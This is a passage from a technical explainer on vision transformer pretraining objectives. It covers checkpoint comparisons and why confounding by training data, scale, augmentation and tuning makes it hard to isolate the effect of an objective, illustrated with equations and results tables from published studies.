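# Separating the pretraining objective from data, scale and architecture in vision transformer comparisons

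## Vision transformers, their training objectives and the public checkpoints

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors and refines them through a stack of similar layers. Most general-purpose image encoders in public use have this design. Language models that accept images also depend on these encoders. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists Gemma 3, Molmo 2 and Qwen3-VL as all using image encoders from the SigLIP family.

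Vision transformers with nearly the same layers can be trained in very different ways. One model learned to sort photographs into labelled categories, another to match pictures with captions, and another to fill in missing pieces of an image. The *objective* is the quantity that training minimises, and a *checkpoint* is a model's weights saved at one point in its training. It is rarely safe to attribute the differences between two public checkpoints to their objectives, because the checkpoints usually also differ in training images, size and several smaller choices. Statisticians call this problem confounding, which means that factors vary together and their effects can't be separated.

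### From pixels to an image representation

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which applies a standard language transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ to produce a vector of fixed width $D$. This vector is called a *token*, the counterpart of a word or word piece in a language model. A 224 × 224 image becomes 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches, 196 with 16-pixel patches and 256 with 14-pixel patches.

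Two additions follow. The model adds a learned position vector to every token, since the tokens otherwise carry no record of where each patch sat. It also puts one extra token at the front, the *class token*, whose starting value is learned and which corresponds to no part of the image. The whole computation then fits in four lines:

$$\mathbf{h}_0 = [\mathbf{c},\ \mathbf{p}_1\mathbf{E},\ \dots,\ \mathbf{p}_N\mathbf{E}] + \text{position vectors}$$
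$$\mathbf{a}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}))$$
$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{a}_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{a}_\ell))$$
$$\mathbf{y} = \text{LN}(\mathbf{h}_L^{\text{class}})$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the starting value of the class token, $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the $i$-th flattened patch, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ holds all the tokens after layer $\ell$ of $L$. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token. Attn is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which information moves between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network that works on each token separately.

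Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the token's current vector, so every token carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. Interpretability researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. Heads and MLP blocks read from it and write to it. Because they write by addition, researchers can ask how much a particular head contributed to the final result.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined three sizes that the field still uses. ViT-Base has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 86 million parameters; ViT-Large has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 307 million; ViT-Huge has 32 layers, a width of 1,280 and 632 million. A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the size and then the patch width.

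The original vision transformer uses the final class token, $\mathbf{y}$, as the image representation. Many later models average the patch tokens instead. SigLIP 2 pools with a small learned attention layer, and *Clipstral* (2026), an encoder from Mistral, takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. This complicates comparisons because "the representation of the image" refers to different things in different checkpoints.

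Models called vision transformers also differ in their components. DINOv3 replaces learned position vectors with rotary embeddings, which encode position in the attention step, and uses four extra tokens besides the class token. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes an encoder with a different normalisation, a gated MLP and no class token.

### Five families of objective

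The practical difference between the families is the data they need. Supervised classification needs labeled images, contrastive training and captioning need images paired with text, and self-distillation and masked reconstruction need only images.

**Supervised classification.** A linear layer on top of $\mathbf{y}$ gives a score $s_k$ for each category, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct category $c$:

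$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on three labelled datasets: ImageNet (1.3 million images, 1,000 classes), its superset ImageNet-21k (14 million images, 21,000 classes) and Google's in-house JFT (303 million images, 18,000 classes).

**Image-text contrastive training.** An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector of length one, $\mathbf{x}_i$ for image $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for its caption. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the other pairings in the batch $\mathcal{B}$ apart. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the version that CLIP made standard as

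$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

where $t$ is a learned scale. One fraction asks which caption in the batch belongs to the image, and the other asks which image belongs to the caption. Their own model, SigLIP, replaces this multiple choice with a yes-or-no question about every possible pairing:

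$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,s_{ij}+b)\big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of image vector $i$ and caption vector $j$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns a score into a probability. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and $-1$ for any other, and $b$ is a learned bias that starts at $-10$ because true pairs are rare. Batch size enters the CLIP loss directly, since it sets how many wrong candidates each image or caption is compared with. When Zhai and colleagues trained both losses on the same collection, the sigmoid loss did better with batches below about 32,000 pairs, and the gap closed at larger sizes. Performance peaked at 32,000 pairs with the sigmoid loss and at 98,000 with the CLIP loss. So even within one family, which loss does better depends on batch size, which the names of the losses don't specify.

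**Captioning.** A text decoder attends to the image tokens and predicts the caption word by word. In its usual form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\log p(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},\ \text{image})$$

Contrastive training compares one pooled vector per image with one per caption, whereas a decoder trained with the encoder can usually attend to every patch token. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of AIMv2, an encoder trained with a decoder that generates image patches as well as text.

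**Self-distillation.** Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, sets out the loss of DINO, the method that gave this family its present shape:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,\,x_2^g\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V\setminus\{x\}} H\big(P_t(x),\,P_s(x')\big)$$

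$V$ contains two large crops, $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$, and several small ones. $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's outputs, converted to probabilities, and $H$ is cross-entropy. The teacher processes only the large crops, so the student has to predict the teacher's output for most of the image from a small part of it. The teacher receives no gradient, and its weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's.

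If both networks gave the same output for every image, their outputs would match perfectly, but the networks would have learned nothing. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and then sharpening the result.

**Masked reconstruction.** The training procedure hides a large share of the patches, and the model predicts them from the rest. For the masked autoencoder, MAE, the target is the pixels themselves, and the loss is the squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

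$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i - \mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2$$

Scardecchia notes that reconstruction methods tend to learn representations that are less semantic than those from methods that discriminate between images, and usually need full fine-tuning to compete. A test on frozen weights therefore puts reconstruction methods such as MAE at a disadvantage.

Released models do not always fit into one family. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combines the DINO loss with a patch-level term in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and must match the teacher's output at those positions. It also adds a regulariser that spreads out the representations within a batch. Later papers emphasise different parts of this combination. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* classes DINOv2 as masked image modelling, while *Revisiting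 Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes its objective as teacher-student distillation. Neither label is complete, but self-distillation is the better one because even the masked term uses the teacher's output, rather than pixels, as its target.

DINOv3 keeps the mixture and adds a term. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that over a long run ImageNet accuracy kept rising while segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, as the patch tokens lost their local detail. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the similarities among an image's patch vectors with those from an earlier copy of the model:

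$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^{\top} - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2$$

$\mathbf{X}_S$ holds the student's normalised patch vectors and $\mathbf{X}_G$ holds those of the earlier copy. The vectors can change as long as the pattern of similarities between them stays the same.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 with the sigmoid loss and a captioning decoder at equal weight, then added self-distillation and masked feature prediction for the last 20% of training. A comparison between SigLIP 2 as "a contrastive model" and DINOv2 as "a self-distillation model" therefore omits the self-distillation in SigLIP 2's own training.

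### Widely used checkpoints

The table gives one prominent model, or range of models, for each name. Most figures come from the models' own papers, but the counts of images seen for MAE and for MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, come from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025). "Images seen" includes repeats, so a model trained ten times on the same million images has seen ten million.

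| Checkpoint | Year | Objective | Training data | Images seen | Image encoder | Patch (px) | Resolution (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 2020 | Classification | ImageNet-21k, 14M labelled images | Repeated passes over 14M | ViT-L, 307M parameters | 16 | 224, then 512 in fine-tuning |
| CLIP | 2021 | Contrastive (softmax) | About 400M web pairs | 12.8B | ViT-B to ViT-L, 86M to about 300M | 32, 16 or 14 | 224 or 336 |
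| MAE | 2022 | Masked reconstruction | ImageNet, 1.3M images | 2.0B | ViT-H, 632M | 14 | 224 |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | Self-distillation with masked feature prediction | LVD-142M, 142M curated images | 1.9B | ViT-g, 1.1B | 14 | 224, then 518 |
| SigLIP | 2023 | Contrastive (sigmoid) | WebLI web pairs | 40B, plus 5B at the final resolution | So400m, 400M | 14 | 224 or 384 |
| MetaCLIP | 2024 | Contrastive (softmax) | MetaCLIP web pairs | 12.8B | ViT-B to ViT-G | 32, 16 or 14 | 224 |
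| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | Contrastive (sigmoid), captioning, self-distillation, masked feature prediction | WebLI, 10B images with 12B texts | 40B | ViT-B to ViT-g, 86M to 1B | 32, 16 or 14 | 224 to 512 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | Self-distillation with masked feature prediction, then Gram anchoring | LVD-1689M and smaller sets | About 4.1B before Gram anchoring | ViT-7B, 6.7B | 16 | 256 |
| Clipstral | 2026 | Contrastive (softmax) | About 7.6B pairs | About 55B | ViT-L, 409M | 14 | 224 to 1,036 |

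Three of the counts multiply the number of passes or steps by the number of examples in each. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, reports 32 passes over 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion pairs in total. DINOv3 trained for a million steps of 4,096 images, and Clipstral for 370,000 steps of about 150,000 pairs.

Fan and colleagues list 45 billion samples for both SigLIP and SigLIP 2, but that figure fits only SigLIP. Zhai and colleagues trained SigLIP on 40 billion examples and then on 5 billion more at each target resolution. Tschannen and colleagues give a total of 40 billion for SigLIP 2, because they changed resolution by resuming the run at 95% of training rather than by adding a stage at the end. They did train the smallest SigLIP 2 models on a further 4 billion.

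During training, SigLIP processed about 24 times as many images as DINOv2, 45 billion against 1.9 billion. Siméoni and colleagues put the largest Perception Encoder model, another image-text encoder, at 86 billion. The models trained with captions processed more images than the image-only models, which makes the effect of the objective hard to separate from the effect of the amount of training.

The number of images processed in training can mislead even when it is similar for two models, because it includes repeats. MAE and DINOv2 both processed about 2 billion images, but MAE made roughly 1,500 passes over 1.3 million photographs, while DINOv2 made about 13 passes over a collection a hundred times larger.

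The dataset names also don't show how closely the training data is related to ImageNet. Oquab and colleagues built LVD-142M by retrieving web images similar to those in curated sets, including ImageNet. DINOv3's training data comes mainly from public Instagram posts, but one training step in ten used only ImageNet images. Those steps used about 400 million images in total, or about 300 passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million. DINOv3 used no labels, but because it trained so heavily on ImageNet images, a good ImageNet score is weaker evidence for its objective than it appears.

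Clipstral, from November 2026, is the newest model in the table. *Clipstral* compares it with 13 open encoders of up to 4 billion parameters, including MetaCLIP 2 (2025), TIPSv2 (2026) and C-RADIOv4 (2026). The recent models are harder to classify by objective than the older ones. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes encoders of 412 and 631 million parameters that were trained to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM 3, so each encoder reflects three training histories. Clipstral uses the plain CLIP loss, but its image encoder started from an internal Mistral model that had received non-contrastive training. Most of the smaller DINOv2 and DINOv3 models are also distilled, from the largest model in their family, and the rows above do not describe their training.

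Older checkpoints stay in use long after better ones appear. *On the Limits of Scale* reports that all three Gemma 3 models it covers use a frozen SigLIP encoder with 417 million parameters. Results about SigLIP or CLIP therefore remain relevant, though they do not automatically apply to the encoders that replaced them.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts, such as the attention heads that respond to particular inputs, the residual stream directions that represent concepts, and the circuits that carry out tasks. Much of this work examines only one or a few checkpoints. A structure found in CLIP but not in DINOv2 may come from training on captions, but it could also come from the other differences listed in the table, some of which are known to have strong effects.

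Changing the training images can change results substantially even when the objective stays the same. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same method for 200,000 steps on different selections of images. Using their final mixture instead of raw web images raised linear classification accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a test of fine-grained species recognition. A score for retrieving pictures of Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 to 85.9.

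Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, describe a comparison that could wrongly suggest that word meaning in a vision model comes from captions. They drew words onto 96 background photographs and subtracted each model's representation of the same photographs with scrambled lettering, which left one vector per word. They then checked whether related words had similar vectors. In CLIP-B, which was trained with captions, 55% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words. The figure was 0% in the largest DINOv2 model and 2% in the largest MAE model, the same as in an untrained network.

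But two DINOv3 models, the 7-billion-parameter one and the next size down, DINOv3-H, both scored 60% without any captions. Size explains part of this, since DINOv3-L scored only 12% and DINOv3-B 0%. It cannot be the full explanation, because Web-DINO-1B, a self-distillation model that Fan and colleagues trained on web images, has a billion parameters and also scored 0%. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the DINOv3 models may have learned from text that appears in the Instagram images, but leave the question open.

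## What "the effect of the objective" means

The effect of an objective is the difference in some outcome between two models that would differ in nothing else. Write $Y(o, r)$ for the outcome, say a probe's accuracy, when a model trains with objective $o$ and everything else about its training is $r$: the images, the architecture, the augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or recolouring), the length of training and so on. The effect of using objective $A$ instead of $B$ is then

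$$\Delta(r) = Y(A, r) - Y(B, r)$$

Two public checkpoints almost never share the same $r$. Subtracting their scores gives a sum of two differences:

$$Y(A, r_1) - Y(B, r_2) = \underbrace{Y(A, r_1) - Y(B, r_1)}_{\text{effect of the objective}} + \underbrace{Y(B, r_1) - Y(B, r_2)}_{\text{effect of everything else}}$$

We could separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the other training conditions if we had a model trained with objective $B$ under conditions $r_1$, but that model usually doesn't exist. Evaluating the two existing checkpoints on a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two effects, but not of either effect alone.

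### The same scores from different causes

Suppose a supervised model trained on ImageNet scores 0.40 on some test, and a self-distilled model trained on web images scores 0.55. The table gives three hypothetical sets of true scores for the four combinations of objective and training images.

| Objective | Images | If only the objective matters | If only the images matter | If self-distillation helps only on web images |
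|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Supervised | Web | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Self-distillation | ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Self-distillation | Web | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The top and bottom rows, the only ones anyone has observed, are identical in all three cases. Yet the effect of the objective is 0.15 if only the objective matters and zero if only the images matter. This is confounding, and training the two missing models would remove it.

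The last column contains an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is a difference between differences:

$$\big[Y(\text{self, web}) - Y(\text{sup, web})\big] - \big[Y(\text{self, ImageNet}) - Y(\text{sup, ImageNet})\big] = 0.15 - 0$$

More training runs reveal an interaction but do not remove it. Here the effect of the objective is zero on ImageNet and 0.15 on web images, so there is no single effect to report. The average, 0.075, is not the effect on either image set, and adding a third set would change it.

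In practice, the effect of the objective can depend on the rest of the training recipe. Fini, Astolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training*, trained CLIP and four variants with an extra loss term on 15 million image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model picks the category whose name best matches the image. With CLIP's basic recipe and a ViT-S/16, all four variants beat plain CLIP, at 32.9% to 34.4% against 32.4%. With a stronger recipe that added image and text augmentation, label smoothing and deeper projection layers, plain CLIP reached 43.1% and the variants 41.8% to 42.9%. The variant that did best with the basic recipe went from 2.0 points ahead of plain CLIP to 0.6 behind. The 0.6-point gap may be noise, so the reversal is doubtful, but the original advantage clearly disappeared. The stronger recipe raised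 every model's accuracy by 8 to 11 points, several times more than any of the extra losses did.

### A real inference: hand geometry

The invented scores above are close to real ones from Shkolnikov (2026), which tested how well frozen encoders represent the bend of human fingers, using 8,000 photographs of hands. The method averages a model's patch vectors for each photograph and fits a linear probe to predict five angles, one per finger, from that average. The score is R², the share of the variation in each angle that the probe accounts for, averaged over the fingers.

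| Model | Training signal | Training images | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-L (transformer) | Category labels | ImageNet, 1.3M | 0.379 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | Category labels | ImageNet, 1.3M | 0.405 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | Category labels | ImageNet-22K, 14M, then ImageNet | 0.455 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Self-distillation | LVD-142M | 0.523 |
| CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 (all ViT-L) | Captions or self-distillation | Web collections of 400M images or more | 0.550 to 0.559 |

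A fifth encoder, InternViT, scored 0.547, and Shkolnikov groups it with the four in the bottom row as statistically equivalent models scoring about 0.55. The ImageNet-only models score roughly 0.15 lower. Shkolnikov attributes the gap to the objective and says that a controlled experiment isolates it.

That experiment holds the images and labels fixed and varies the architecture. A convolutional network, the older design that slides small filters across an image, did slightly better than a vision transformer. This is decent evidence that the cluster doesn't lead merely because its members are transformers, although the two networks also differ in size (198 million and 304 million parameters). The experiment doesn't test whether the objective or the images produced the lead.

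The other comparison keeps the objective and architecture fixed and changes the data. Moving ConvNeXt-L from ImageNet to ImageNet-22K, which has ten times as many images, raised R² by 0.050, about a third of the gap. Some of that gain may come from ImageNet-22K's finer labels. Still, even CLIP, which has the smallest collection in the table's bottom row, trained on nearly thirty times as many images as ImageNet-22K contains.

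The study includes neither a self-supervised model trained only on ImageNet nor a label-supervised model trained on web images. MAE is a public example of the first, but the second is hard to find because web images don't come with category labels.

The make-up of the cluster is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. CLIP and DINOv3 have very different objectives but score within 0.005 of each other, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar objectives and differ by 0.033. All the models in the cluster were trained without category labels, but they were also all trained on very large web collections. Given these results, the objective could account for most of the 0.15 or none of it.

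Even a clean comparison would measure the objective's effect on finger angles, not on geometry in general. When Shkolnikov probed for head pose, the clustered encoders no longer scored alike, with DINOv3 at 0.607 and SigLIP 2 at 0.455. On the rotation of rigid objects, the encoders all scored about 0.70.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same inference in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*. They fine-tuned six public ViT-L encoders to label every pixel of outdoor scenes. They write that the comparison varies only the pretraining objective, and they attribute the 4.7-point spread in scores to pretraining alone. That is defensible if "pretraining" means everything that happened before fine-tuning, but not if it means only the objective. Two of the encoders share the CLIP objective, and their scores differ by 2.5 points, more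 than half of the spread.

### The loss alone, or the whole recipe

Suppose somebody trains the missing models. They still have to decide what "everything else" covers, and there are two sensible answers. One holds every setting fixed and swaps only the loss, which gives $\Delta(r)$ as defined above. The other compares whole recipes, where a recipe is the objective together with its augmentation, optimiser settings, batch size, schedule and auxiliary modules. Each objective then gets the best settings available to it within some budget $R$, on the same images and with the same image encoder:

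$$\Delta^{*} = \max_{r \in R} Y(A, r) - \max_{r \in R} Y(B, r)$$

Anyone choosing an encoder for a product needs $\Delta^{*}$, because they wouldn't deploy a badly tuned model. Testing whether learning from captions causes some internal structure requires $\Delta(r)$, preferably at several values of $r$, because the structure might instead come from colour augmentation that one recipe includes.

The two can differ widely. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers rather than objectives, but the same logic applies. They trained a ViT-B/16 to identify plant species with AdamW, the usual optimiser, and with Muon, a newer one that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In the table, "mixing" means blending pairs of training images and softening their labels, and "random augmentation" means randomly distorting images and erasing patches. Scores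 are percentage accuracy, averaged over species.

| Settings | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and random augmentation | 16.30 | 37.70 | 21.40 |
| Mixing only | 18.28 | 35.84 | 17.56 |
| Random augmentation only | 28.90 | 33.57 | 4.67 |
| Neither | 25.50 | 31.52 | 6.02 |
| Each optimiser at its best | 28.90 | 37.70 | 8.80 |

Each row is a fair comparison for some question. Muon wins in every row, but its lead in the top row is more than twice as large as when both optimisers have settings that suit them. A paper that reported only the top row would therefore exaggerate Muon's lead under suitable settings.

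### What usually comes with a loss

Some parts of a recipe are habits that have grown up around a loss, and others belong to its definition.

| Part | Where it usually appears | Can an experiment separate it from the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and blur augmentation | Self-distillation; absent from MAE | Often, depending on the method and the amount of data |
| Multiple crops | Self-distillation | The small crops, yes; the two large ones, no |
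| Batch size | Everywhere | Not for CLIP, whose loss compares examples within the batch |
| Text tower (the text encoder) | Image-text contrastive training | No, although users can discard it after training |
| Decoder or predictor | Captioning, masked reconstruction and some newer methods | No, although its size is a free choice |
| Schedule | Everywhere | Yes, but objectives may need different lengths of training |

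The training schedule is the easiest factor to overlook. *ViTAMINS* (2026) collects published ImageNet results for ViT-B models. The supervised model in its list trained for 300 passes over the data, the masked-reconstruction method SimMIM for 800, and MAE for 1,600. The losses don't require these schedules, so an experimenter can train every method for the same number of passes, but this may stop one method long before it has finished improving.

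Batch size is harder to separate from the objective. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) introduced an image-text loss that uses no mismatched pairs. A small predictor network maps each image's vector to its caption's vector, another does the reverse, and a separate term keeps the vectors spread out. When the batch size increased from 1,024 to 4,096, LeVLJEPA's accuracy stayed the same within noise, while CLIP's rose. So even when both losses are trained with the same batch size, the size chosen affects how well CLIP's loss performs.

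Their predictor is an auxiliary module that isn't part of the finished image encoder, yet its depth affected zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which was 7.4% with one hidden layer and about 13% with four. Such a module can't be held fixed across objectives, because CLIP has no predictor. At most, an experimenter can keep the image encoder the same, report the module's size and count its compute in the training budget.

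*Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) ablates DINO's crops on ImageNet with a ViT-L/16. It measures nearest-neighbour classification and correspondence, which is how often patch vectors match a point on one object to the same point on another object of its kind. Removing the eight small crops cut classification from 79.1% to 72.4% but correspondence only from 32.0 to 31.2. Replacing the differently placed large crops with four recoloured copies of one crop did far more damage, leaving classification at 22.4% and correspondence at 20.1. DINO's objective therefore consists of comparing different parts of an image, and the small crops are an optional addition that helps classification.

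Even the terms within one loss can interact. Sunagad and colleagues found that DINOv2's masked-prediction term raised correspondence by 10.5 points, but training with that term alone gave a correspondence of 6.8 and a classification accuracy of 1.8%. They did not vary the batch size or the slowly updated teacher, because changing either would also have disturbed training stability.

### Augmentation as part of the objective

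In supervised training, augmentation changes the input and leaves the target alone. Writing $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of random changes, the loss for a model $f$ on an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\ \ell\big(f(a(x)),\, y\big)$$

In self-distillation the target comes from an altered copy too, so $\mathcal{A}$ appears on both sides:

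$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{a,a' \sim \mathcal{A}}\ H\big(P_t(a(x)),\, P_s(a'(x))\big)$$

Changing $\mathcal{A}$ changes what the student has to predict. If the two copies differ in colour, the student lowers its loss by ignoring colour. Scardecchia therefore treats the choice of views as a way of defining the prediction task. If so, colour augmentation is part of the objective, and removing it should hurt performance. This is consistent with earlier experiments, in which the older self-supervised methods SimCLR and BYOL lost 27.6 and 13.1 points on ImageNet when they kept only cropping and resizing.

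Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this on DINOv2. Their "original" setting gives each crop its own random colour changes, blur and flips. "Shared" applies the same changes to every crop of an image, which still adds variety across the dataset but doesn't train the student to match crops with different colour changes. "Crop and resize" drops those changes, and "crop" drops random resizing too. The table gives the results for a ViT-L trained for 500 epochs on LVD-142M, the DINOv2 dataset.

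| Augmentation | ImageNet linear probe (%) | The same, without masked prediction (%) | ADE20k segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 | 44.8 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 82.6 | 44.4 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 82.1 | 43.5 |

Removing nearly all augmentation lowered the score on ImageNet by 1.0 point, or by 1.9 when the masked-prediction term was also removed. The gap between "original" and "shared" shrank as the data grew, from 1.3 points on ImageNet to 1.0 on ImageNet-22K and 0.4 on LVD-142M. The paper concludes that augmentation helps mainly by making a small dataset behave like a larger one, and that learning to ignore colour is secondary.

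This is persuasive for accuracy, but the networks still differ internally. The same paper compared a model's vectors for 16 altered copies of one image and found that their average similarity fell from 0.69 with the original augmentation to 0.56 with cropping alone. Cropping alone also raised traffic-sign recognition by 4.8 points and lowered logo recognition by 3.2. Anyone comparing internal features would be comparing networks that treat colour differently, even though their ImageNet scores nearly match.

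The finding also doesn't extend to every method. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (October 2026) tests JEM, a newer method, with a ViT-L on ImageNet-22K. JEM tolerated the removal of masking or of small crops, but removing the independent colour changes "greatly degrades" both classification and segmentation. The paper attributes this to the network matching pixel-level details instead of content. Shorter training may also contribute, since JEM ran for 250,000 steps against 625,000 in the long DINOv2 runs, and Moutakanni and colleagues found that augmentation matters more in short training. The safest reading is that whether colour augmentation is separable depends on the rest of the objective, the amount of data and probably the schedule.

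For images other than everyday photographs, the choice of augmentation can determine whether self-supervision appears to work. *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) reports that DINOv2 with its standard augmentation reached 66.7% on microscope images, about the same as the 66.6% from a supervised model trained from scratch. With augmentation suited to the instrument, DINOv2 reached 80.4%.

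### Identical settings or equal tuning effort

Many benchmarks use one set of hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for all methods. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026), which compares self-supervised methods on images of single cells, fixes the augmentation for every method so that differences are "attributable strictly" to the methods and network designs. The inputs still differ, because DINO gets two large crops and six small ones while SimCLR gets two views. Equalising them would mean removing crops from DINO's usual recipe or adding crops to SimCLR's.

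The larger problem is that shared settings favour whatever they were tuned for. Moutakanni and colleagues found this with DINOv2 on ImageNet. With settings tuned for long runs on large datasets, the "crop and resize" model reached only 49.6%, and augmentation seemed indispensable, as earlier papers had said. With settings tuned for short runs on ImageNet, the same model reached 78.7%. Changing the learning rate alone brought it to 74.2%, which is most of the difference. An experimenter who had held everything fixed would have measured $\Delta(r)$ correctly, but at an $r$ that suits only one side of the comparison.

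The obvious alternative is equal tuning effort, where every objective gets the same number of trial runs and keeps its best. This approximates $\Delta^{*}$ but has its own biases. A loss with one sensitive setting is easier to tune in twenty trials than a loss with five. An established method also starts from defaults that many groups have refined, so it has had more tuning in total than a new method given the same number of trials.

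The choice of score to tune for also matters. Sunagad and colleagues varied the size of DINO's crops and found that classification peaked when each crop covered 40% of the image, while correspondence between different objects peaked at 60%. Tuning for ImageNet accuracy would therefore have left DINO below its best on correspondence. This would put DINO at a disadvantage on correspondence when compared with an objective that does best on both tasks at the same setting.

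Kuhn and colleagues used a mixture of the two approaches. They trained CLIP, SigLIP and LeVLJEPA with the same ViT-B/16, the same 92 million image-text pairs and a batch size of 4,096, for 819 million samples seen. On a smaller dataset, they chose each method's learning rate from a small grid. For the main runs, they kept LeVLJEPA's settings from the smaller dataset but used the defaults of OpenCLIP, a widely used open implementation, for CLIP and SigLIP.

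| Outcome | CLIP loss | SigLIP loss | LeVLJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot (%) | 47.32 | 50.78 | 42.45 |
| ImageNet, linear probe (%) | 65.75 | 66.34 | 65.42 |
| ADE20K segmentation, linear probe | 20.90 | 19.24 | 23.15 |

The order reverses between the top row and the bottom one. The contrastive models are therefore unlikely to have been simply undertrained, because they would then have lost in every row. Tuning may still have affected the comparison. A batch of 4,096 is small for CLIP, and Kuhn and colleagues note that methods like it typically use tens of thousands. If people chose OpenCLIP's defaults mainly by zero-shot accuracy, a different search might also have found settings that improve segmentation.

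## Training on the same images with and without language

In 2025, two groups each trained CLIP and DINO models on a single set of images, so they could compare the objectives without also changing the images. Their conclusions appear to conflict. The smaller study attributes better reading of text in images and finer recognition to captions, while the larger one finds that image-only training can match CLIP.

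### Ten million images

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two ViT-B/16 encoders from scratch, one with CLIP and one with DINO, on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of web images with captions. Both trained for 20 epochs (passes over the data) with the same optimiser, learning rate and schedule. Only CLIP received the captions. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent. Its last column gives the official CLIP release's lead over the official DINO release on the same tests.

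| Test | CLIP | DINO | CLIP's lead | Official CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 90.7 | 92.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7 | 54.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 | 6.5 |

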